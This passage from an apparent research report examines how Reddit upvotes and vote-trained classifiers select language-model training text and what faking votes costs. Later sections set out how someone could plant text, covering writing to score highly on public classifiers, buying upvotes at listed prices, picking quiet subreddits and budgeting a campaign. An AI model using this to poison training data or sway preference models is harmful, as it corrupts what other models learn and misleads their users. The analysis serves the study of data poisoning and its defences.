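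The format of the classifier's examples, rather than the votes on them, may well explain the higher scores. OpenHermes and ELI5 both consist of questions or instructions followed by answers, and many of the CORE tests also use questions. A classifier trained on such examples may learn to select explanations addressed to a questioner, which could improve the scores even if nobody had voted on the examples.

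The OpenWebText2 result is also evidence against votes as the explanation. Every page in that corpus passed a vote threshold, yet the corpus produced the lowest CORE score in the table. This is not a clean test either, because the threshold was looser than the one for ELI5 answers and the pages are mostly articles. But it shows that a vote threshold alone is not enough to make a good set of examples.

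Classifiers trained without votes have done about as well as the DCLM classifier. *Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared models of one billion parameters, each trained on 30 billion tokens chosen in a different way, by their average score on seven tests. Random selection scored 28.1 and the DCLM classifier 31.2. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, which learned from a language model's ratings of how educational each page was, scored 31.1. The paper's own method, which also uses no votes, picks examples on which better models reliably make better predictions. It scored 33.4.

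The DCLM classifier seems to pick up more than format. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted web pages by topic and format and measured how much of a filter's benefit comes from changing the mix of the two. For FineWeb-Edu, copying the mix alone reproduced up to 84 per cent of the gain. Copying the DCLM classifier's mix worked considerably worse, so the classifier must also be choosing better pages within each topic and format. The ELI5 voters may have contributed to this ability, but so may the OpenHermes examples.

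### What the classifier responds to

Because fastText gives every word a fixed weight, researchers can see which words raise or lower a trained classifier's score. Shum and colleagues found that the words with the highest positive weights in the DCLM classifier include "Why", "Answer:", "assistant.", "Generate", "Question:" and "AI". Most of them are typical of exchanges with a chatbot. "ELI5" is also on the list, with a weight of 419, compared with 672 for "Why".

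The classifier gives weight to "ELI5" because the tag appears often in the good examples and rarely elsewhere on the web. People in that subreddit put it at the start of their questions. It doesn't indicate whether an answer is clear or correct, and the classifier would have learned it just as well from threads with terrible answers.

The words that count most strongly against a page include "Comment", "Posted", "Post" and "Re:", which are left over from blog and forum pages. Discussion sites still do well overall. When Shum and colleagues ran the classifier over a large sample of the web, Reddit pages supplied 0.53 per cent of the text it selected. In a random selection from the same sample, Reddit was not among the fifteen largest sources, which puts its share at about 0.06 per cent or less. The classifier also favoured physics and mathematics forums, Stack Overflow and Hacker News. The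 pages it selected were shorter than average, at about 2,500 characters compared with 3,500.

The classifier therefore brings a lot of Reddit text back into the corpus through Common Crawl, without requiring a minimum score. It can select a page that resembles a good ELI5 thread even if Reddit users voted the page down.

### Who has used it since

Soldaini and colleagues filtered the web pages in Dolma with simple rules instead of trained quality filters, and warned that such filters select text by "inherently ideological" criteria. Within a year, Ai2 had adopted the DCLM classifier. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the team applied it to their pretraining web text to find better pages for midtraining. The threshold was loose and kept about 65.6 per cent of the pages.

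IBM researchers Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) also used the DCLM classifier in *GneissWeb*, as one of several filters that reduced a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens to about 10 trillion. They combined it with a second fastText classifier, trained on synthetic textbooks and similar machine-written text, plus pages that a language model had rated as educational. They also added readability filters. A page's resemblance to ELI5 threads therefore matters less here than it did in DCLM.

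For Olmo 3, Ai2 trained its own version of the classifier. The good examples were again OpenHermes and ELI5, plus two collections of chatbot conversations, so the ELI5 threads probably make up a smaller share than before. The team sorted its web pages into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 tiers by classifier score, then repeated the best pages and dropped the worst. In the example in *Olmo 3*, the top 5 per cent of pages appear seven times each and the bottom 40 per cent not at all. The team also drew 22.5 per cent of the midtraining mix from web pages in the top 10 per cent.

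The approach was still common in 2026. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the DCLM classifier as widely used for filtering Common Crawl. The paper also reports that the classifier keeps too little text related to programming, and that models trained on its selections were worse at code than models trained on a deliberately varied selection. This is to be expected, since the classifier looks for text that resembles its examples, and few of them resemble code.

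### What changes for someone planting text

Faking votes on a few threads has very little effect on a classifier. If someone got 100 fake ELI5 threads into a set of 200,000 good examples, those threads would make up 0.05 per cent of the set, and each would need a best answer with a net four upvotes and at least two other comments.

The effect on the ranking of web pages is even smaller than this suggests. If ε is the fake share and F(x) is how common a text is among the fakes, the ratio that ranks pages changes from P/Q to

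(1 − ε) × P/Q + ε × F/Q

The first term lowers every page's ratio by the same 0.05 per cent, so their order doesn't change. The second term adds 1 or more only for text at least 2,000 times as common in the fakes as on the web. An invented product name could be that common, but fastText averages over all the words in a page, so one such name in a 500-word article would hardly move its score. To change which kinds of pages the classifier scores highly, a manipulator would have to control thousands of threads or change what the whole subreddit upvotes.

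New votes cannot affect the existing classifiers, because Ai2 took its ELI5 threads from a dataset that Fan and colleagues published in 2019. Only a classifier trained on newer threads could be affected.

Writing in the style the classifier favours is much easier and needs no votes. Li and colleagues released their classifier, and Ai2 has published the one for Olmo 3. Anyone can download either one, score a draft, and revise it until it ranks among the top few per cent of web pages. The word weights indicate which changes would help. Phrasing an article as a question with a direct answer should raise the score, and so should removing the comment section and the posting date.

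The page must still appear in Common Crawl and pass the other filters. For Olmo 3, these included a list of blocked sites, rules against spam phrases and repetition, and three rounds of removing duplicates. A well-written article on an ordinary website would normally pass them.

Repetition also gives manipulators a reason to raise a page's classifier score beyond the minimum needed for inclusion. Under Olmo 3's scheme, a page in the highest tier of its topic can appear up to seven times in training, while a mediocre page may appear once or not at all. Under WebText's rule, upvotes beyond the threshold did not make a page appear more often.

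Developers can reduce this risk by keeping their classifier private or by combining several. A private classifier is harder to test against, but if it resembles the public ones, it may be easy to guess which text it will score highly.

### Votes as preference labels

Votes can also teach a model which of two answers is better. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained preference models, which give an answer a numerical rating, on pairs of responses from Stack Exchange and Reddit. They treated the response with more votes as the better one. They also used Wikipedia edits that other editors had reverted. The preference models then needed fewer comparisons from paid human raters to learn what people wanted.

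Developers use preference models in the later stages of training to reward a chatbot for answers that the models rate highly. A manipulated vote could therefore influence how a chatbot answers, as well as what text it trains on. No fixed number of votes guarantees success, because the manipulator's preferred answer has to outscore a rival answer. However, in a thread where most answers score 1 or 2, one or two extra votes may be enough to reverse the order.

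### What the leading companies disclose

All of these recipes are public, and most come from nonprofit or academic projects. The companies with the strongest models do not publish their current filters. Soldaini and colleagues found in 2024 that the developers of GPT-4, Claude and Google's PaLM 2 disclosed little or nothing about their pretraining data, not even its size. Companies that release a model's weights are often no more open about its data. Li and colleagues noted that the documentation for Meta's Llama, Mistral's models and Google's Gemma gives at most a coarse description of the data, and Gohari and colleagues made the same criticism in 2025.

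Companies that build leading commercial models may use vote thresholds, classifiers trained on well-scored threads, or neither. A company with a licence for Reddit's data could apply any vote rule to recent posts without outsiders knowing. The public recipes show which methods researchers have found useful, and a company could easily have adopted the same ones, but the recipes cannot show how many votes, if any, a post needs today to enter a leading commercial model's training data.

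## Do upvotes pick out better training text?

Researchers have tested whether upvotes reflect what readers value, whether they favour accurate pages over false ones, and whether models trained on upvoted pages perform better. Among links that attract a fair number of votes, scores reflect readers' preferences quite well but accuracy only weakly. The evidence on model performance is mixed, and in two experiments selecting by popularity produced worse training data.

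### Do scores reflect what readers value?

A link's score depends on both what readers think of it and how many see it. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, tried to separate the two. He defined a link's quality as the score it would get if every link were shown to the same number of people, without its current score. This reflects what voters like under those conditions, which can differ from accuracy or good writing.

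To estimate it, Stoddard recorded the votes and page positions of links every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014. The data came from several large subreddits and from Hacker News, a similar site for technology news. His model assumes that the number of votes a link receives in ten minutes varies randomly around an average of

exp(p + q + a × age + b × log S)

p depends on the link's position on the page, q is fixed for each link, age is the time since posting, and S is the score so far. The last term allows for herding, voters' tendency to follow the votes they can already see. Fitting the model gives an estimate of q for every link, and so of how many votes it would attract if all links had equal positions. For Reddit, Stoddard multiplied this vote estimate by the share of upvotes minus the share of downvotes, so that a link with many downvotes would not count as good.

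Reddit links have no independent record of their true quality, so Stoddard checked the method on MusicLab, an earlier experiment with unknown songs. Its organisers had divided visitors to a music site into nine groups. Eight groups saw songs ranked by downloads, while the ninth saw them in random order with no download counts. Stoddard's method used data from the first eight groups to predict the ninth group's downloads. The predictions were close, except that they were all too low by a similar factor.

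He then compared estimated quality with actual scores, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.80 on Hacker News. On Reddit it ranged from 0.54 in the world news subreddit to 0.75 in a subreddit for interesting facts. Few mediocre links became very popular, and few excellent ones ended with low scores.

This is good evidence for votes in general but weak evidence about a threshold of three. Stoddard had to leave out links that disappeared before he had recorded them five times. The median Reddit link in his data had 38 votes, and none had fewer than three. Links near WebText's threshold are therefore among the lowest-voted in his data or missing from it.

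Luck matters most for links with few votes. Stoddard looked at Hacker News links that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of posting. The page where each link started depended on which other links happened to be competing with it. Links that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

Many good links also fail at first. According to Stoddard's summary, Gilbert's *Widespread Underprovision on Reddit* (2013) found that over half of popular images on Reddit were reposts. The same picture might get no upvotes the first time and thousands the second or third. "Underprovision" is an economist's word for too few people doing a shared job, in this case voting on new posts.

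Stoddard found a similar pattern for YouTube videos posted to Reddit's main video subreddit in 2012. He counted a post as popular if its score was in the top tenth, which meant 23 or more. Of the videos that had over a million YouTube views and became popular on Reddit, only 59 per cent did so on their first submission. Videos with over a million views had been posted an average of 3.6 times, compared with 1.5 times for all videos.

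A corpus builder who keeps a page if any of its submissions reaches three upvotes will therefore catch some good pages on a later attempt, but a good page posted only once has a single chance. The repost figures also give some support to EleutherAI's summed rule, because the number of submissions is some indication of a page's appeal. However, they do not address the problem of one person posting the same link three times.

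### Do votes favour accurate pages?

*Political Bias and Factualness in News Sharing* (Weld, Glenski and Althoff, 2021) covers all 559 million links posted to Reddit between January 2015 and August 2019, about 35 million of which led to news outlets. The news links were rated with Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets for political bias and rates their factual reliability on a six-point scale from very low to very high. Because links get more votes in larger communities, the researchers divided each link's score by the average score in its community.

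News from extremely biased or unreliable outlets received about 20 per cent fewer upvotes than other news, but that difference is too small for a low threshold to exclude those outlets. If a reliable story would score 50, an equivalent story from an unreliable outlet might score 40, and both are far above a threshold of three. The difference could matter only for links that are already close to the threshold.

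The penalty also varies between communities. Communities that mostly shared right-leaning outlets were 85 per cent more accepting of the least reliable outlets than left-leaning and neutral communities. Someone who wants votes for a false story can therefore post it in a more accepting community.

Voters also did not reward reliability itself. No category of news, however factual, scored significantly above its community's average, because non-news posts tended to score higher.

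Moderators and developers may be able to exclude much of this material by blocking whole communities instead. Weld and colleagues found that 109 communities, about 0.5 per cent of those they analysed, accounted for 99 per cent of potential exposures to extremely biased or unreliable news, which they estimated from subscriber numbers. A corpus builder, however, counts a link in a tiny subreddit as much as one in a huge subreddit. Links were spread more widely across communities than exposures were, so blocking those 109 communities would remove less than 99 per cent of the unreliable pages.

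The ratings apply to whole outlets, so a story from an unreliable outlet can still be true. The study also does not cover errors on personal blogs or other non-news pages.

### What passed the threshold in practice

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, examined the text that passed the upvote filter. They had OpenWebText with its web addresses and a copy of OpenAI's WebText without them. By searching for near-copies, they found at least 2.3 million documents that appeared in both. They could then look up these documents' addresses in OpenWebText, compare them with a list of news sites rated for reliability, and use archived Reddit submissions to find where users had posted each link.

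| What the audit found | Documents |
|---|---|
| In both corpora, from news sites of low or mixed reliability | At least 272,000 |
| In OpenWebText, from links shared on banned or quarantined subreddits | At least 212,000 |
| In both corpora, from links shared on banned or quarantined subreddits | At least 63,000 |

At least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents had appeared in r/The_Donald, a quarantined subreddit (one that Reddit restricts but still hosts). About 4,000 had appeared in r/WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned.

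The 272,000 documents are 12 per cent of all 2.3 million shared documents, not of only those with a reliability rating, as Gehman and colleagues describe them. Some of the shared documents must come from sites with no rating, so the share among rated documents is probably higher.

Perspective API, a commercial program that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text rude or disrespectful, rated 2.1 per cent of OpenWebText documents and 4.3 per cent of WebText documents as toxic. WebText had the higher rate even though OpenAI, which built it, had also blocked a list of offensive subreddits. Earlier research estimated that roughly 0.1 to 3 per cent of online content is abusive, so neither corpus was unusually clean. The program makes mistakes and tends to overrate toxicity in African American English and in text that mentions minorities.

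These counts show that the vote rule let through a good deal of unreliable and offensive text. They don't show how much it kept out, because Gehman and colleagues did not audit the links that scored below three. Some of these documents may also be worth including. Someone in a banned subreddit may have linked to an ordinary newspaper article, and some developers may want a model to read propaganda so it can recognise it.

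### Does upvoted text make a better model?

In an early test, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) compared the results of training the same model, Google's T5, on different corpora. The main corpus, C4, came from one month of Common Crawl and was cleaned with simple rules that removed duplicates, pages containing offensive words, and text that was not in sentences.

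To imitate WebText, they kept only pages whose addresses were on a list from a public project to rebuild that corpus. This left about 2 GB of C4's 745 GB, because most web pages never appear on Reddit. They therefore downloaded twelve months of Common Crawl, applied C4's cleaning rules and then the Reddit filter, and got 17 GB.

Each model had about 220 million parameters and trained on roughly 34 billion tokens, so training went through the smaller corpora several times. The team then trained each model further on specific tasks and tested it. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tests, and SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia passages.

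| Corpus | Size | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 745 GB | 83.28 | 80.88 | 71.36 |
| C4 without the cleaning rules | 6.1 TB | 81.46 | 78.78 | 68.04 |
| WebText-like | 17 GB | 84.03 | 81.42 | 71.40 |
| News sites only | 35 GB | 83.83 | 80.39 | 72.38 |
| Wikipedia and books | 20 GB | 83.65 | 82.08 | 73.24 |

The WebText-like corpus did as well as C4 or slightly better on these tests, with about a fortieth of the text. It did slightly worse on three translation tests. Simple cleaning mattered more than the Reddit filter. Cleaning raised the SuperGLUE score by 3.3 points, and adding the filter raised it by another 0.04.

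Small corpora built without the Reddit filter also performed well. Text from news sites alone did about as well as the Reddit-filtered text, and Wikipedia and books did better on two of the three tests. The T5 team attributed most of that advantage to similarities between the corpus and particular tests. For example, one SuperGLUE task draws many of its passages from fiction.

Even the small gain from the Reddit filter may have had little to do with votes. The T5 team compared web pages in general with pages that someone had posted to Reddit and that had passed the threshold. If people mostly post pages they think are worth reading, the decision to post could explain the whole gain. A direct test, which the T5 team did not run, would train one model on links that scored 3 or more and another on links that scored 1 or 2.

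Later evidence is no more favourable, since OpenWebText2 came last on CORE in Li and colleagues' classifier tests.

### Code with more stars

GitHub, a site for sharing software, has a similar signal. Users can star a project to bookmark it publicly and show approval, although some project owners buy fake stars. *SantaCoder* (2023), a paper from an open research project called BigCode, reports a test of using stars to choose training data for a model that writes code.

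The team started with 268 GB of Python, Java and JavaScript files and kept only those from projects with at least five stars, which removed about 69 per cent of the data. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the filtered data and an identical one on the full set, processing 118 billion tokens each time. The figures below give the percentage of problems solved within 100 attempts on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems. In the third test, the model had to fill in a missing line exactly.

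| Language | HumanEval, all files | HumanEval, starred | MBPP, all files | MBPP, starred | Missing line, all files | Missing line, starred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 35 | 30 | 54 | 49 | 64 | 54 |
| JavaScript | 33 | 30 | 64 | 59 | 61 | 57 |
| Python | 36 | 31 | 67 | 63 | 42 | 37 |

The model trained on starred projects did worse in all nine comparisons, but this may be because it had less than a third as much distinct code to learn from. The BigCode team pointed out that its HumanEval score fell behind early in training, which suggests that data quality was also to blame. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since the team did not train a model on a random sample of the same size, which would have separated the effect of data quality from that of a smaller dataset. In one other test, writing descriptions of Python functions, the starred model did slightly better than the baseline,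 which the team attributed to the larger share of Python in its data.

The team did not establish why stars were a poor guide. It may be because a star applies to a whole project, while the model trains on single files. A famous project contains plenty of dull configuration code, and a student's unstarred exercise may be closer to the short problems in the tests. Reddit votes have less of this problem because each applies to a single link, but voters may be responding to the headline rather than the linked page, which is the text that enters the corpus.

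### Popular posts as junk

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), Xing, Hong and colleagues treated popularity as a sign of bad data. They continued the pretraining of four existing models on posts from X, formerly Twitter. They defined junk as posts shorter than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none of these reactions. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens. They then gave every model instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests.

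The fullest reported results are for Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model from Meta. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that the model answered after reasoning step by step, the version trained on control posts scored 72.1 and the version trained on junk posts scored 57.2. The original model scored 77.2, so even the control posts did some harm. Versions trained on mixtures of junk and control posts scored in between.

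The junk posts were both shorter and more popular than the control posts, so Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment for each property separately. Each cell in the table gives the result for the control posts first and the junk posts second. RULER tests whether a model can find and use information in a long text. On AdvBench, a higher score means the model is more likely to follow harmful instructions.

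| What distinguished the junk | ARC-Challenge | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short length only | 75.2 → 65.2 | 90.1 → 73.2 | 61.2 → 89.8 |
| High popularity only | 70.7 → 54.1 | 83.9 → 70.2 | 64.8 → 71.2 |
| Both | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 68.0 → 88.8 |

Popularity alone lowered the science score by 16.6 points, while short length alone lowered it by 10. Length had the larger effect on the other two tests. Xing and colleagues do not report matching the popular and unpopular posts for length, so the two effects may not be fully separated.

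Popular posts may do more harm because of what makes people react to them. In the combined experiment, the junk posts were angrier, more insulting and much more negative than the control posts. About 5 per cent of the junk posts were exact duplicates, compared with 14 per cent of the control posts. Popularity filtered out copies in this sample, but the posts that remained were still worse for the model.

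This result may not apply directly to WebText. The popular posts were roughly the top 3 per cent of the sample by reactions, while a Reddit score of 3 requires only two upvotes. The count on X included hostile replies and had no equivalent of a downvote. Reddit links also lead mostly to full web pages, which are much longer than posts on X.

The training was also unusually concentrated, with a small set of posts repeated three times and no ordinary text mixed in. When only 20 per cent of the posts were junk, the Llama model's scores on ARC-Challenge and RULER were almost the same as with none. Training with smaller adjustments at each step also reduced the damage. A newer and more capable model, Qwen3 4B, lost only about 4 points on ARC-Challenge. The experiment is stronger evidence against selecting the most popular posts than against requiring a few votes. It also suggests that raising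 a threshold from 3 to 500 could select a different and worse kind of text.

### Above and below the line

A threshold of three is better at removing junk than at ranking what remains. Suppose n people vote on a link and a fraction q of them vote it up. Counting the author's automatic vote, the link's score is

1 + n × (2q − 1)

To rise from its starting score of 1 to 3, the link needs at least two more upvotes than downvotes. With two voters, both must approve. With ten voters, 60 per cent approval is enough, and with a hundred, 51 per cent. Passing therefore depends on the size of the audience as well as its opinion, so a divisive link in a large subreddit can pass while an excellent one in a quiet subreddit fails because only one other person voted for it.

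Spam usually fails an upvote threshold because most of it attracts no votes and the rest attracts downvotes or a moderator's attention. In an invented example, 1,000 links include 400 spam pages, 500 mediocre pages and 100 excellent ones. If 1 per cent of the spam, 28 per cent of the mediocre pages and 40 per cent of the excellent ones pass, the corpus contains 4 spam pages, 140 mediocre pages and 40 excellent ones. The filter has cut the share of spam from 40 per cent to about 2 per cent, but most of the corpus is mediocre and 60 excellent pages are gone.

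Scores above the line do contain some information, as Stoddard's correlations show, but the rule ignores it.

### Whose votes count

Choosing text by Reddit score favours the subjects that interest Reddit's users. Gehman and colleagues object that this decides whose language and views a model learns from, and they note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. A page on a subject that few of them care about may never be posted, and so never receive a vote. The selection can also be very narrow, as with the T5 team's filter, which kept less than 0.3 per cent of C4.

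A developer who trains on upvoted news will also get roughly the political mixture that Weld and colleagues found in their data, unless they correct for it. There, 53 per cent of news links went to outlets rated centre-left, and links to extreme-right outlets outnumbered those to extreme-left outlets by about 22 to 1. The ratings use American definitions of left and right, so they may describe other countries' news poorly.

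### The case for the rule

Radford and colleagues claimed only that the threshold roughly indicated which links people had found interesting, educational or funny, and two votes from strangers are reasonable evidence of that. The rule was also far cheaper than paying people to review web pages by hand.

The upvote rule worked well enough for its time. GPT-2 learned a surprising range of skills from WebText, and the T5 team found that text filtered by Reddit upvotes could match a much larger corpus on most tests. The main drawback for developers was how little text the rule left. Twelve months of Common Crawl produced only 17 GB of filtered text, and the T5 team recommended using much larger corpora whenever possible.

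## How many fake votes does a link need, and what do they cost?

A Reddit link that no one else votes on needs two fake upvotes to reach a score of 3. In November 2026 sellers advertised upvotes at about two cents each, so passing the threshold would cost about four cents. Even at much higher prices, the votes for a few hundred links may cost less than the labor of posting them.

### Counting the votes

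Suppose real readers cast u upvotes and d downvotes on a submission. Since its score starts at 1, the number of fake upvotes it needs to reach a threshold T is

v = T − 1 − (u − d)

A link needs no fake votes if its score already meets the threshold. With WebText's threshold of 3, a link that nobody else has voted on needs two fake upvotes. One real upvote reduces that number to one, and one real downvote raises it to three. The same numbers apply to comments under Dolma's rule.

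Fake downvotes can also keep a page out. A link with a score of s falls below 3 after s − 2 downvotes, so a link with 3 points fails after a single downvote. An attacker would need 29,998 accounts to do the same to a link with 30,000 points. Under the per-post rule, the page still passes if another submission of it does.

If a corpus excludes removed posts, as Dolma does, a manipulator has to post more links to make up for removals, but each link still needs the same number of votes. The votes spent on removed posts are wasted. A manipulator who loses one link in five to removal has to post about 313 to keep 250.

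The choice of subreddit affects both u and d. In a quiet subreddit, nobody votes either way, so a link needs exactly two fake votes. In a subreddit whose regulars like the subject, real upvotes may supply some or all of the votes needed. A busy subreddit has more people who might downvote the link, but many links there go unseen, and those need about as many fake votes as a link in a quiet subreddit.

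A subreddit's size matters far more for reaching its front page than for meeting a vote threshold. Researchers at the consulting firm Thinkst, whose fake accounts Vice described, easily got posts onto the front page of r/netsec, a computer security subreddit with about 130,000 subscribers. They had less success in r/worldnews, which had more than 6 million subscribers and many more votes to compete with. Two extra votes would have met a threshold of 3 in either subreddit.

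### How many links pass without help

At most half of the posts in the University of Notre Dame voting experiment, first reported in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), reached a score of 3. In Mills's record of March 2009, 47.5 per cent of submissions drew no outside vote, so at most 52.5 per cent could have reached 3.

Neither source gives the exact share that reached 3. A working guess that fits both is that 47 per cent of links stop at 1, 13 per cent stop at 2 and 40 per cent reach 3 or more. The average link would then need

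0.47 × 2 + 0.13 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 = 1.07

fake votes. A manipulator who waited to see which links fell short would thus need about half as many votes as one who bought two for every link. The figures behind this guess are more than ten years old and cover every kind of post, including spam. A page that suits its subreddit should do better, and an obvious advertisement should do worse.

Glenski and colleagues also estimate that only 0.25 per cent of Reddit's daily visitors vote on the items they view, which helps explain the shortage of votes. At that rate, about 800 people have to see a link before it collects two votes, even if every voter approves. Two accounts can therefore supply as many votes as an audience of several hundred. The estimate is rough because the experiment did not count viewers.

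### What one extra vote did

The Notre Dame experiment tested how a single vote affects the votes that follow. A program picked the newest post on Reddit every two minutes and assigned it at random to one of three groups. It upvoted 30,998 posts, downvoted 30,796 and left 31,225 alone. The program cast its vote after a random delay of up to an hour and recorded the post's score four days later. The researchers subtracted their own votes, so any remaining difference between the groups came from other people.

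| Compared with untouched posts | One random upvote | One random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Average final score | 11.02% higher | 5.15% lower |
| Median final score (2 for untouched posts) | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of reaching 1,000 | 7.9% higher | No clear change |
| Chance of reaching 2,000 | 24.6% higher | No clear change |

The increase in the chance of reaching 2,000 is relative. If one post in a thousand would reach that score without the extra vote, the vote raises the rate to about 1.25 in a thousand. This figure is less certain than the change in the average, because very few posts score that high and the researchers gave no margin of error for it. The 2015 paper and the longer one that Glenski and Weninger published in 2016 report the same experiment on posts, so their matching numbers are not independent confirmation.

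The effect also varied by community. Among the 500 subreddits with the most posts in the sample, an upvote made a statistically significant difference in 22 per cent, and a subreddit's size did not predict whether it was one of them. For posts, a vote cast after an hour had about as much effect as an immediate one.

The 2016 paper also reports a similar experiment on 96,486 comments. A random upvote did not significantly raise a comment's average score, so someone trying to get a comment past Dolma's threshold should expect little help from later voters. A random downvote lowered the average score by 37.4 per cent. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, and Glenski and Weninger suspect that one early downvote can push a comment out of that default view.

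These results partly disagree with an earlier experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), which Glenski and Weninger summarise. On a smaller social news site, one upvote significantly raised a comment's final score, while one downvote had little effect. The site listed comments by time, so an upvote could not move a comment up the page, and the extra votes must have come from people reacting to the vote itself. Users also had friends on the site, who might have defended a downvoted comment. On Reddit an upvote also moves a post up the page, and Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the effect they found to that.

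### Herding, fame and a score of 3

Early votes matter for fame because Reddit's ranking rewards them. Stoddard gives the formula that ordered links within a subreddit in 2014:

log(score) − age / 750

With age in minutes and logarithms to base 10, a tenfold rise in score offsets 750 minutes of age, or twelve and a half hours. A rise from 1 to 3 offsets 0.477 × 750, or about 358 minutes. Two early votes therefore rank a link level with one posted about six hours later that has no votes yet. In a busy subreddit, six hours can determine whether anyone sees the link. *Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting* (Carman, Koerber and colleagues, 2018) also addresses the relationship between boosted scores and visibility.

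Herding adds almost nothing at a threshold of 3. After the researchers subtracted the random upvote, the median post's score was still 2, so a typical post gained only the fake vote. The large gains went to posts that were already doing well and would have passed anyway. A manipulator who buys two votes for an ignored link gets it to a score of 3 even if nobody else sees it.

A downvote matters more. After researchers downvoted randomly chosen posts once, the median post had a score of 1 excluding that vote, or 0 on Reddit's own count. It would need three more upvotes to pass, while the median untouched post needed one.

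### What sellers charge

The lowest current price comes from Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), an article on a small news site. It lists what sellers advertised on 2 November 2026:

| Item | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| One upvote | $0.02 |
| One downvote | $0.01 |
| A custom comment | $0.20 |
| A new account | $0.093 |
| An account registered in 2022 | $0.555 |
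| A post from an account at least two months old with 500 or more karma | $15 |

These are sellers' prices, and a buyer may not get what the seller promises. Novaknown estimated that lifting a planted post into the range that chatbots tend to quote takes 20 votes, which cost about 40 cents. Meeting a corpus's three-point threshold takes a tenth of that, or two votes.

Older research suggests that the price of a vote is at least plausible. Héder (2018), in *A black market for upvotes and likes*, recorded the jobs posted between February 2016 and February 2017 on a website where people earn a few cents for small online tasks. Clients offered a total of $5,434 for 77,104 Reddit upvotes across 539 campaigns. That is 7 cents a vote, or nearly 8 cents with the site's usual 10 per cent fee. These were actual job offers, so they are better evidence than an advertisement, although Héder could not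 see campaigns open only to invited workers.

The average Reddit campaign was for 143 votes and cost about $10 before the fee. The buyers presumably wanted visibility, because 143 votes would have been enough to get 71 ignored links over a threshold of 3. Héder concluded that small campaigns hardly matter against celebrities with huge followings but can change the order in a small community. On one marketing forum, where a typical post drew about ten replies, a client sought 30 favourable comments for $3.30.

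Prices for the same service vary widely. *An analysis of fake social media engagement services* (Nevado-Catalán, Pastrana and colleagues, 2023) collected the price lists of 58 online shops every day from March to August 2020. The median price of 1,000 likes was $1.43 on Instagram and $9 on YouTube. The price of 1,000 YouTube comments ranged from $5 to more than $130 in a single month, partly because some were custom-written or came from a chosen country. Even identically described services had different prices in different shops, since many sellers resell each other's stock. At two cents each, 1,000 Reddit upvotes cost $20, which is more than the median price of 1,000 Instagram or YouTube likes in 2020, so two cents is not suspiciously low.

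### The price of an account

Sellers of votes usually supply the accounts that cast them, but submitting the link also requires an account. The advertised price of nine cents for a new Reddit account is close to the price on some other sites. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a report from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, compared the prices of fake accounts in three markets in 2025. Accounts cost an average of 0.8 euro cents for Instagram, 1.3 for X, 8.6 for Facebook and 11.6 for Bluesky. Only accounts on the Russian network VKontakte were much more expensive, at 71.5 cents.

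Many sites ask for a phone number and text it a code, so part of the price of a fake account is renting a number that can receive the code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in Science, introduced an index of the daily price of these codes in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average code cost $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia in the year to July 2025. It cost $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification.

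Cheap verification codes often fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's codes worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. If a buyer pays the average American price for every attempt, a working account costs about $1.24 with the first provider and $0.29 with the second. The University of Cambridge quotes prices for X, TikTok and several other sites but not for Reddit, so these figures indicate only the likely scale of what a Reddit account would cost.

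*How 2 reporters successfully gamed Reddit* (Martinez) describes an investigation by two journalists who found good accounts on sale for $10 to $150, depending on the accounts' age and karma. The journalists said they spent $200 to put two planted stories at the top of their subreddits. That is $100 a story, or 2,500 times the four cents that a score of 3 would cost at the 2026 price. Someone targeting a quiet subreddit that accepts new accounts has little reason to buy an expensive one.

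### How many bought votes last

A fake vote helps a link only if it still counts when someone records the score. Between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought comments, likes, shares and views for 126 of their own posts on seven sites, which did not include Reddit. After four weeks, the share of this activity still online was 43 per cent on X, 56 per cent on YouTube, 79 per cent on Facebook, 84 per cent on Instagram and 100 per cent on Bluesky.

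Deleting a fake account does not always remove its activity. VKontakte had deleted 96 per cent of the fake accounts after five weeks, but about 70 per cent of their activity was still there after four weeks. Sellers may also bear some of the loss, since Nevado-Catalán and colleagues found that many services promise to replace removed activity for a few weeks or months.

There is little evidence from Reddit itself on how many fake votes last. Moderators of r/netsec identified only 20 of Thinkst's 50 fake accounts, but moderators cannot cancel votes, so this does not show how many were removed. Glenski and Weninger checked their voting accounts periodically and were confident that all their votes counted. However, they voted on random posts, and a campaign for particular links may fare differently. Assuming that half of fake votes last is cautious, since that is close to the worst result in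 the NATO centre's test.

### The bill for 250 links

The cost of a campaign can be written as

C = L × v × c / r + A × a + L × w

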